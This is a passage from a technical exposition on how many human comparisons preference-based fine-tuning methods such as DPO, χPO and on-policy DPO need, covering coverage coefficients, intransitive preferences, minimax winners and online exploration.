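An evenly split pair needs 400 comparisons for the same precision. Estimating a gap of 5 therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero. The factor in the theorem is far larger because the proof uses worst-case bounds at several steps.

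Dividing all rewards by 5 would not help, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes their scale. The smaller rewards would predict preferences much closer to 50/50 than those annotators report.

The size of a large gap matters when two good responses appear in the data only against a bad one, even though a few labels are enough to show that each is better than the bad one. Suppose A is 5 units better than C, and B is 4.5 units better than C. Annotators prefer A to C 99.3% of the time and B to C 98.9% of the time. The dataset needs about 7,800 comparisons with C, half for each response, for the difference between A and B to reach two standard errors. If annotators compared A with B directly, 68 would be enough. An offline learner has to use whichever pairs the sampling distribution produced, so the number of extra comparisons that a large range requires depends on how many of those pairs are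 close.

Long tasks can make the reward range large. When a trajectory has $H$ steps, each worth up to 1 unit, and the learner sees one noisy score for the total, Ren and Xie prove that about $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough for a plain regret of $\varepsilon$. They also prove that $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ can be necessary even with constant coverage. Their version for preferences has the same dependence on $H$ and coverage, up to constants of the preference model. But those constants may grow exponentially with $H$, because the total reward has a range of $H$ and the variance factor under Bradley–Terry is about 22,000 for a gap of only 10.

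### The curvature of the loss

The choice of loss also affects how well a fit to the labels determines the policy. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) write DPO, IPO and several related methods as losses on the log-ratio gap between two responses. They bound the distance between the learned policy and the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair. The bound depends on the curvature of the loss and on coverage.

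Their assumptions show why. Let $c$ be the curvature, in the sense that a mean squared error of $e^2$ in the log-ratio gaps raises the expected loss by at least $ce^2/2$. If training brings the loss to within $\epsilon_n$ of the minimum, the mean squared error is at most $2\epsilon_n/c$. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the error in the policy's log-probability, after subtracting its average over the data for each prompt. Then

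$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{benchmark}}\big[\Delta^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{C\,\epsilon_n}{c},$$

where $C$ measures how much these errors can grow between the data and the benchmark policy's responses. Halving the curvature has the same effect as doubling the coverage coefficient.

The logistic loss has curvature $p(1-p)$ in the reward gap, which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature at every gap. On a standard summarization benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than the logistic loss, which they attribute to curvature. Removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the log-ratios made the policy slightly but consistently worse.

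The study was small, and the losses differ in their targets as well as their curvature. Minimizing the logistic loss estimates the reward gap, while minimizing the squared loss estimates $2p-1$, up to scale. That quantity is 0.91 for a gap of 3 and 0.99 for a gap of 5, so the squared loss avoids the flat part of the logistic curve by barely distinguishing large gaps from one another. This may be sensible when the labels contain little information about those gaps, but it doesn't extract more information about the reward.

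The squared loss also makes the theorem's realizability assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2 under Bradley–Terry. The squared loss then has a target log-ratio gap of 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and 0.76 for the outer pair. A policy's gap for the outer pair is the sum of its gaps for the neighbouring pairs, so a policy that fits both neighbouring pairs has an outer gap of 0.92. No policy fits all three targets, so the theorem's benchmark does not exist. It does exist if preference probabilities are linear in the reward gap.

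The analysis is also loose for long responses because it assumes a bound on the magnitude of every response's log-probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a log-probability of −1,082 or lower. The assumption then allows gaps so wide that, at $\beta=0.05$, the curvature of the logistic loss falls below $10^{-90}$ at the extremes. A guarantee based on this minimum curvature is too weak to be useful, though the average curvature over the pairs in a dataset can be much larger.

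### From rates to real datasets

None of these formulas predicts how many comparisons a language model needs. With $R=1$, $V=2$, a comparator with coverage 4 and a target regret of 0.1, χPO's bound requires about $7\times10^{15}$ comparisons for a network with seven billion 16-bit weights, even without its numerical constant. It still requires 400 million for a model with only 1,000 weights that can each take 100 values. Yet several methods have improved real models with the 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback.

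The rates are more useful for comparing ways of collecting data. If a bound describes the main source of error, a dataset that lowers the comparator's coverage coefficient from 1,000 to 10 reduces error as much as collecting 100 times more comparisons of the old kind. When developers can choose what to collect, pairs of good responses that are close in quality can be far more informative than pairs with an obvious winner.

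Tests of the rates have used much simpler problems than language. In simulations with two possible responses, Zhao and colleagues found that the regularized regret fell roughly as $1/n$ under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. They also ran a test with images of handwritten digits as prompts and the ten digits as responses. Under the KL penalty, worse coverage clearly raised the regret at small sample sizes, but the difference faded as the sample grew. The worst-case rate has coverage as a multiplier at every sample size, so it was too pessimistic for that problem.

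To find out how many comparisons a real model needs, a developer would have to train on subsets of increasing size and have people judge the outputs. The theory suggests which curves to fit to the results, but the constants have to come from the experiment.

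## Preferences that no reward function explains

These sample sizes, like nearly all the guarantees so far, assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, there may be no true reward for the learner to estimate, no matter how many comparisons it has.

### A cycle among three responses

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

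A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry still returns a reward, and that reward depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each. Of the pairs with two different responses, only 1 in 37 compares A with C. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward is 0.59 higher for A than for B and 0.59 higher for B than for C, so it predicts that 76% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 33% do. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO then learns a policy that gives A 95% of the time, and a policy that always gives C beats that policy in 65% of comparisons.

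It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices can be intransitive and argues that pooling diverse groups makes the problem worse. It also notes that reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly in practice. That figure is weak evidence of cycles, because even a perfect Bradley–Terry model predicts only 73% of labels correctly when the reward gap is 1.

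Ye and colleagues also trained preference models, which take both responses as input together, and compared them with reward models trained on the same data. The preference models were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate at picking the better answer to reasoning questions. On chat and safety, the two kinds of model were within 2 points of each other. The gain on reasoning could come from processing the two answers together, even if the preferences contain no cycles.

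### The minimax winner

Without a reward, one can still ask how often one policy beats another. Let $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the chance that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, with no assumption about where it comes from. Huang and colleagues rescale it to $\ell^*(x,y,y')=2P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)-1$, which is 1 for a certain win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a certain loss. Write $\ell^*(\pi,\pi')$ for its average when one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$. The minimax winner is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

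$$\pi_{\text{MW}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\;\ell^*(\pi,\pi').$$

In the cycle, the minimax winner gives each response one third of the time and ties with every opponent. If $\Pi$ contains every policy, a minimax winner exists, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the policy that always gives the highest-reward response is a minimax winner.

The duality gap takes the place of regret:

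$$\mathrm{DG}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ell^*(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ell^*(\pi,\pi')=2\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ell^*(\pi',\pi).$$

The two terms are equal because one side's win is the other's loss. The gap is 0 for a minimax winner and 2 for a policy that some opponent always beats. For the policy that always gives A, the strongest opponent wins two thirds of the time, so the gap is 0.67.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

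When a reward function explains the preferences, single-policy coverage is enough to compete with a comparator. Huang and colleagues prove that it is not enough for general preferences. Their Theorem 7.1 gives two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner with an $L_\infty$ coefficient of at most 2. For every algorithm and every sample size $n$, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of the two problems.

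The construction has one prompt and four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $a$ and $b$ each have probability one half, so the data contain neither $c$ nor $d$. In both worlds, annotators are split evenly on every pair among $a$, $b$ and $c$. The worlds differ only in how these responses do against $d$:

| Response | Wins against $d$, first world | Wins against $d$, second world |
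|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50% | 0% |
| $b$ | 0% | 50% |
| $c$ | 100% | 0% |

Always giving $a$ is a minimax winner in the first world, and always giving $b$ is one in the second. Both policies have coverage 2. But in either world the data consist of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in which each wins half the time, so the learner cannot tell which of them would lose to $d$.

| Policy | Gap in the first world | Gap in the second world |
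|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 0 | 2 |
| Always $b$ | 2 | 0 |
| Always $c$ | 0 | 2 |
| Always $d$ | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ half the time, $c$ and $d$ a quarter each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Response $c$ makes $d$ risky. Without $c$, always giving $d$ would be a minimax winner in both worlds, so the learner could choose $d$ without any data.

The two gaps add up to at least 1 for every policy, so the expected gap is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. The constant of 1/8 in the theorem is therefore conservative. (The case split in the printed proof also omits policies that give $a$ or $c$ between a quarter and half of the time, but the direct calculation includes them.)

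In the earlier two-world argument, the data lacked the best response. Here a minimax winner appears in half of all draws, but the data lack the opponent needed to identify it. Judging a policy by its worst matchup requires data on its strongest opponents as well as on its own responses. This problem could not arise under Bradley–Terry, because an even split between $a$ and $b$ would mean equal rewards, so both would do equally well against $d$.

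The failure at every $n$ depends on a response having probability exactly zero, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO. If $d$ had a probability of one in a million, the failure could be overcome, but only with a very large sample, because it would take 500,000 pairs on average to get one comparison that includes $d$.

### Unilateral coverage

The missing comparisons are between the minimax winner and its possible opponents. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) had already identified this requirement, called unilateral coverage, for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Unilateral coverage means that the data cover every pair of strategies in which at least one player follows its equilibrium strategy.

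Their proof uses two games in which each player has two actions. The data contain three of the four action pairs, and the fourth is worth 0 in one game and 1 in the other. No algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 in both games, even though only one pair is missing. Huang and colleagues needed a new construction because preference games are symmetric between the players and these two games are not.

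For preference data, Huang and colleagues define the unilateral coefficient as

$$C_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;x,\,y,\,y'}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{MW}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

In the cycle example, the minimax winner gives A and C 6.7 times as often as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and all-policy $L_\infty$ coverage is 20. Their product is $C_{\text{uni}}=133$.

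In general games, unilateral coverage requires less than full coverage, because the data may omit pairs in which both players deviate. This advantage largely disappears when each pair consists of two independent draws from one model, since data that cover every response also cover every pair. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a regression-based method for training policies, shows that the unilateral coefficient lies between the all-policy $L_\infty$ coefficient and its square. The paper conjectures that general preferences make this stronger requirement necessary.

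### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues show that a weaker condition can be enough, using an iterative version of χPO based on self-play. It works as follows.

1. Fit a preference model $\hat\ell$ to the comparisons by least squares. If annotators prefer one response 70% of the time, the best prediction for that pair is 0.4.
2. Start from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, sample an opponent's response from the current policy and score every response by how well $\hat\ell$ predicts it would do against that opponent.
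3. Move the policy towards high-scoring responses, with the mixed chi-squared penalty for leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a second penalty for moving far from the current policy. As in χPO, this is a regression on probability ratios, here over $m$ unlabelled pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Return an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The mixture of policies over rounds matters when preferences form a cycle. In the example, the reference policy mostly gives B, so the first rounds favour A. Once A is common, C scores best, and once C is common, B does. A single round's policy may be easy to beat even if the mixture is close to the minimax winner.

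The guarantee compares two opponents of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, the strongest in $\Pi$ and the strongest that the data cover. Let $\Pi_C$ contain the policies whose chi-squared divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $C$ at every prompt, and define

$$\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ell^*(\pi,\hat\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}\ell^*(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant,

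$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)+C\left(\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal L|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}\right)\right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the class of preference models and $V$ bounds the implicit-reward expression in the regression. The proof assumes that $\mathcal L$ contains the true preferences and that $\Pi$ contains the exact solution of every possible update. The term with $m$ shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs grows, and these pairs are easy to obtain.

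Since $\hat\pi$ is unknown in advance, a guarantee made before training requires the data to cover a nearly best opponent for each policy the algorithm could return. The impossibility example violates this condition. In the first world, $d$ always beats $b$, but no covered response does better than tie with $b$, so $\mathrm{subopt}$ is 1 for the policy that always gives $b$. If the data also contained a response that beat $b$ 95% of the time, $\mathrm{subopt}$ would be 0.1, and the comparisons would show that $b$ is weak.

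Under Bradley–Terry, the highest-reward response is the strongest opponent of every policy. The data then need to cover only that response to each prompt, which is again single-policy coverage of the optimal policy. In the cycle, each response is the strongest opponent of another, so the data must cover all three.

This result is consistent with Cui and Du, who consider conditions that depend only on which pairs the data contain. The condition for iterative χPO also depends on which response wins, and it can hold in an easy game even when unilateral coverage fails.

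The bound still requires many comparisons. In the cycle example, no policy has a chi-squared divergence above 9.5, so $\mathrm{subopt}$ is zero at $C=9.5$. With this $C$, 1,000 policies, 1,000 preference models and $\delta=0.05$, the labelled term falls to 0.1 at about 2.6 million comparisons, ignoring the constant. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of $C$, although Huang and colleagues describe it as proportional to $C$ in their discussion of the theorem.

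### Pessimism and regularized games

Ye and colleagues had earlier applied pessimism to general preferences. Their target is the minimax winner of a game in which both players pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The algorithm works like the confidence-set method for rewards, but the set contains preference models, and the worst case is over both opponents and models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent is at most

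$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathcal C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the class of preference models. The coefficient $\mathcal C$ measures how much a model's error can grow between the data and comparisons of the minimax winner with any opponent. This resembles unilateral coverage, but it counts only errors that models in the class can make. The drawback is again computation, whereas iterative χPO needs only standard regressions.

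*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that pessimism is unnecessary for this regularized target. Its method fits the preferences by least squares and solves the fitted game as if it were exact. Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap falls as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for Ye and colleagues' method.

As with rewards, the faster rate comes from the curvature that the KL penalty adds. A player who departs from the best response loses exactly the penalty weight times the KL divergence between the player's policy and the best response. Each best response is a softmax whose log-odds change linearly with the opponent's policy, so this loss is at most proportional to the squared change in that policy. Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry between the players' gains and losses to bound the distance from equilibrium by the estimation error. The gap is therefore on the order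 of the squared error, which falls as $1/n$.

| | Ye and colleagues | Iterative χPO | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | KL-regularized minimax winner | Plain minimax winner | KL-regularized equilibrium |
| Protection against errors | Worst model in a confidence set | Mixed chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
| The data must cover | The winner against every opponent | A nearly best opponent of the learned policy | The equilibrium policy against every opponent |
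| Error falls as | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ |

Pessimism also helps less here than it does with rewards, because unilateral coverage already includes every response an opponent might give. Zhang and colleagues do without the confidence set but still require unilateral coverage. They also give a self-play version whose last policy has the same guarantee, plus an optimization error that falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so a developer could deploy that one policy instead of a mixture.

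Other work considers broader classes of games. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies games with several steps, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) studies games where the players' interests need not be opposed. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adds private information and still assumes a form of unilateral coverage.

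Ye and colleagues doubt that such coverage is realistic for language models. They cite a training run in which the average probability ratio to the initial model exceeded $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between instruction-tuned Gemma models with 7 and 2 billion parameters, when the larger one supplied the data. A divergence that large from policy to data implies $L_1$ coverage of at least $10^{198}$. Their own coefficient could be far smaller if the preference model generalizes well, but nobody can compute it for a real network.

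## New comparisons on the policy's own responses

The guarantees so far assume a fixed dataset, but developers can often pay for more comparisons. The argument for collecting them on the trained policy's own responses has four steps.

1. An error in the fitted reward does harm only on responses that the trained policy or the comparator gives.
2. A fixed dataset may contain no comparisons of those responses.
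3. A cautious learner then avoids them, and so gives up any that are better than the ones it knows.
4. Only new labels can show which of them are better.

Much of the motivation comes from experiments reported in 2024 by Tang et al. and Tajwar et al., in which on-policy training did better than offline training.

The first two steps follow from the regret decomposition. The two-world argument supports the other two, unless responses share features that let the learner extrapolate. Unlabelled samples, such as those HyPO uses, cannot replace the new labels, and more labels on old responses do not fully replace them. *OPRIDE* includes a bound for a learner that chooses which trajectories to compare, but only from a fixed pool of $N$. Part of the learner's error falls as $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the coverage, no matter how many labels it collects. With $C = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, that part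 is about 0.1 before other factors.

The four steps show that labels are needed on the right responses. They do not require the trained policy to write those responses, although sampling from it is the obvious way to get them.

### Which errors on-policy labels correct

In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, DPO with 100 comparisons and $\beta=0.1$ gave the rare bad response 59.6% of the time, because the fitted reward ranked it highest. If annotators label 100 new pairs sampled from the DPO policy, about 48 of them compare the bad response with the baseline, which is enough to expose the mistake with roughly 95% reliability. Another 100 pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would contain an average of 0.5 such comparisons.

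When the fit overrates a response, the policy gives it often and annotators soon see it, but they may rarely see a response that the fit underrates. In the same example, DPO almost never gives the rare good response, and fewer than one new pair in 10,000 would contain it. The learner can still identify that response as good because it considers only two reward functions and can rule one out. With more candidate reward functions, an underrated response could stay untested for a long time. In the regret decomposition, on-policy labels reduce the term for the learned policy's overrated responses, but they reduce the term for the comparator's underrated responses only if the policy samples those responses.

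### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues explain why plain on-policy training can nevertheless work well. Instead of treating coverage as a constant, they follow how it changes as the sampling policy changes. Their policies are linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where the feature vectors $\phi$ have length at most 1 and the parameter vector $\theta$ has length at most $R$. The target $\theta^*$ is the vector of reward weights divided by $\beta$. In this section, $R$ is therefore a bound on the parameters and not the reward range. The algorithm repeats three operations.

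1. Draw $n$ prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have an annotator label each pair.
3. Fit the DPO loss to the new batch alone, with the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference policy, and sample from the result in the next round.

An example with two responses shows the effect of repetition. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives response B once in 1,000 draws and response A otherwise. B's reward is 0.69 higher than A's, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy gives each response half the time, and annotators prefer B in 67% of comparisons. Each round uses 100,000 pairs, but a pair is informative only if it contains both responses. The table assumes that each round's estimate is off by one standard error.

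| Round | How often the sampling policy gives B | Informative pairs | Standard error of the policy's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 200 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 18% or 82% | 29,800 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 47% or 53% | 49,800 | 0.095 |

The first estimate is poor, but even with an error of 1.5 in the log-odds, the resulting policy gives both responses often. The second batch is therefore about 150 times as informative as the first. An offline learner would need about 15 million pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to match the precision the on-policy learner reaches with 200,000.

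Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. They measure coverage by the variance of the features, as described earlier. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coefficient with which any policy within distance $r$ of the target covers the target policy. It is 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If the current parameters are within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$, then after the next round, with high probability,

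$$r_{k+1}^2\;\le\;A\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the factors that do not depend on $r_k$, including a logarithmic one. If $n$ is large enough, $r_{k+1}$ is smaller than $r_k$, so the next batch comes from a region in which every policy covers the target better. That makes the next error smaller again.

To shrink the distance by a constant factor, a round needs a batch proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. With the worst-case value $C(r)=e^{2r}$, that ratio first falls and then rises as the policy approaches its target:

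| Distance to the target | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{2r}/r^2$ | 881 | 45 | 7.4 | 20 | 122 |

Poor coverage wastes labels far from the target. Coverage is good near the target, but high precision takes many labels. Kim and colleagues assume that $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is convex, or replace $C(r)$ with an upper bound whose square root is convex. A batch size that works at both ends then works everywhere in between.

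A first batch that is too small can make things worse. If the first round in the two-response example used only 1,000 pairs, about two would compare A with B. There is an 11% chance that annotators would prefer A in both comparisons. With $R=7$, the fit would then push the parameter to its limit, and the next policy would produce B less than once in a million draws. A second batch of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly contain no comparison of A with B, and this algorithm doesn't reuse the first batch.

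### The difference in total labels

Write $C$ for $C(R)$, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the distance between the learned parameters and $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to labelled pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ needs, in the worst case, on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. This applies to every offline method, pessimistic or not. Their hard cases have one prompt and $d$ responses without shared features. The target policy is nearly uniform, but the reference policy gives some responses very rarely. Only about one pair in $C$ carries information about a rare response, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ informative pairs.

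If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, so that rewards stay within a fixed range, on-policy DPO needs a total of about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

comparisons, up to further logarithmic factors. Offline, the learner pays for coverage and precision at the same time, so the two multiply. On-policy, it pays for coverage while it approaches the target and for precision once coverage is good. The $R^2$ appears because a parameter is a reward divided by $\beta$: an error of $\varepsilon$ in the parameters corresponds to a reward error of only $\varepsilon/R$.

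With $C=10{,}000$ and $R=5$, and ignoring constants, the two formulas give:

| Target distance $\varepsilon$ | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 25 million |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two requirements are about 1,000,000 and 40,000 comparisons. There is no advantage when a rough answer is enough, and the ratio approaches $C/R^2=400$ when the answer must be very precise.

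These targets are strict because the regularized regret is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2$. With $\beta=0.2$, a distance of 0.1 already means a regret of at most 0.002. The offline bound is also consistent with the fast rates for regularized regret. Regret is proportional to the square of the parameter error, so a bound that scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the parameter error scales as one over the regret.

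Developers can reduce the total number of comparisons further by changing the batch size between rounds. If $C(r)$ grows somewhat faster than $r^2$, Kim and colleagues prove that the batches can shrink during the approach, before one large final batch. The total is then on the order of the first batch plus the last, or $10{,}000+2{,}500$ in the example at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The number of rounds no longer depends on $\varepsilon$.

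### What the comparison takes for granted

The most important assumption is that every label reflects the preferences the policy is meant to learn. Kim and colleagues note that the policy otherwise converges to the preferences of whoever labels the data. Human labeling is too slow for many rounds, so developers usually have an AI model label the new pairs. Suppose the AI judge scores long answers 0.3 units of reward higher than people do. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's odds of a long answer end up 20 times too high, and more rounds reduce the uncertainty in those odds without correcting them. A developer who replaces a fixed set of human labels with on-policy AI labels may exchange poor coverage for this kind of bias.

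If a reward model supplies the labels, the learner can use its scores directly, which is called reward distillation. Kim and colleagues prove that, because the scores contain no random noise, the error in the fitted function falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. It stops falling when it reaches the reward model's own error. The theorem covers general function classes, but it needs an extra assumption on how coverage grows, because in such classes a small average error can occur alongside a large probability ratio.

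The on-policy total also has a hidden factor of $e^{4\beta R}$, where $\beta R$ bounds the size of the rewards. Like the exponential factor in χPO's bound, it comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Setting $\beta$ to about $1/R$ makes this factor a constant. Without that choice, Kim and colleagues claim an advantage over offline learning only when $\beta$ is below ¼ and the target error is below roughly $e^{-4\beta R}$. That threshold is 0.018 when $\beta R=1$ and 0.000006 when $\beta R=3$.

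The other constants are large too. With ten features, the most favourable variance the theorem permits, $\beta R=1$, $C=10{,}000$ and the distance halving in each round, the stated batch-size condition requires about 11 billion comparisons per round, before including a logarithmic factor. The figure of 40,000 therefore describes how the total grows and does not estimate how many comparisons must be labelled.

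The analysis also assumes that the optimal policy is exactly linear in fixed features and that the target policy's features vary in every direction. If the policy class does not contain the target, fresh labels may not help at all, as Shi and colleagues showed with a linear example.

Finally, the first batch comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its size must still be of order $C$. After that, on-policy training no longer needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C$ for each further digit of precision. If $C$ is $10^{20}$, however, even the first batch is too large to collect, and neither method is feasible.

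### On-policy DPO in experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested summarization on TL;DR. They trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters for five rounds, and a larger reward model labelled each new pair. They ran every condition five times and used an AI judge to compare the summaries with those of the starting model. On-policy DPO improved quickly and stayed ahead, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off early and declined after the first pass.

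For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as annotator. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, on which the starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | | |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | | |
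| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

Preference distillation is DPO that uses the reward model's predicted preference probabilities instead of sampled labels. The off-policy figures come from three passes for the first two methods and five for REBEL.

All three methods with an off-policy version did better on-policy, although on-policy DPO was behind after its first round. It finished 4.2 points ahead, or 2.4 points without the length correction. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, on-policy and off-policy DPO had similar scores, and each did better on three. The chat results have no error bars.

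The summarization experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage. The on-policy learner got new labels in each of five rounds, while the offline learner made five passes over the first round's labels, so the on-policy learner had five times as many labelled pairs. A cleaner test would give the offline learner the same number of new pairs from the starting model. The theory predicts that the on-policy learner would still do better, but this experiment can't confirm that.

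REBEL's decline in its last rounds has a separate explanation, which Kim and colleagues predicted. REBEL penalizes distance from the previous round's policy rather than from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the effect of the reward accumulates over rounds. If two responses start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$, exact updates give the better response 73% of the time after one round, which is the regularized optimum, and 99.3% after five. The calibrated version prevents this accumulation by subtracting the part of the reward that the policy already reflects, and it kept improving. However, the difference between the two versions at the fifth round is only 1.2 points.

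### Online learners also pay for a poor starting model

The first batch in Kim and colleagues' theorem is not an artefact of their proof. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a lower bound for online DPO, which samples one new pair from the current policy in each round and refits to all pairs collected so far. They consider a single prompt with two responses and any $\beta$ below about 0.087. For some reference policy, every policy that online DPO produces in the first

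$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds has a regularized regret of at least 1/8, with constant probability.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the good response once in 100,000 draws, it takes about 50,000 pairs to appear. Until then, each pair contains two copies of the other response, so comparing them provides no signal for changing the policy. The learner is guaranteed to fail for only six rounds at $\beta=0.05$, but for 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$.

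Foster and colleagues prove a related bound that holds for any algorithm, however cleverly it explores. It concerns the number of responses that the learner has to sample, and not the number that someone has to label. In their construction, one hidden response has a high reward. The learner can draw from any policy in the linear softmax class, but a draw is unlikely to produce that response unless the policy's parameters already point almost exactly at it. It can search through the parameters, which takes exponentially many draws in the number of features, or it can sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ until the response turns up. When there are enough features, the learner needs on the order of

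$$\min\big\{C_\infty,\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

draws, where $C_\infty$ is the optimal policy's $L_\infty$ coverage by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, unless it labels a constant fraction of all possible responses. Kim and colleagues cite both results as showing that any learner needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. For Foster and colleagues' theorem, that is a statement about computation.

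The distinction is useful because drawing responses is usually much easier than labelling them. Foster and colleagues use it in SpannerSampling, an algorithm that first draws many pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and requests labels only when the difference between the two responses' features is not well represented among the labelled pairs. The number of features then limits the number of labels, however many pairs the algorithm draws. In a second phase, the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and labelling new responses, and it treats the fitted reward as zero wherever the labelled pairs leave it uncertain.

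With ten features, rewards up to 1, and both $\beta$ and the target regret at 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 labels, again ignoring constants. This bound does not depend on coverage, but the bound on the number of draws does, and it is $10^{14}$ at $C_\infty=10{,}000$. The final policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because for each response it draws up to about $C_\infty$ candidates from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and rejects most of them. Foster and colleagues analyse numerical rewards, but they say the algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

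They also show that the computation required can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, if the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form. This would matter greatly for long responses, because their probability ratios multiply across tokens. It is unknown whether real models have that form.

### Optimistic exploration

Plain on-policy sampling finds underrated responses only by chance, whereas an optimistic learner looks for them. Among the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well, it acts on one that predicts a high value. The resulting policy is good if that prediction is correct. Otherwise, annotators soon see the overrated responses, and the next fit corrects their estimated rewards.

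Xie and colleagues turn this principle into a small change to DPO called exploratory preference optimization (XPO). In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one response $\tilde y$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, obtains a label, and then minimizes, over all $t$ pairs collected so far,

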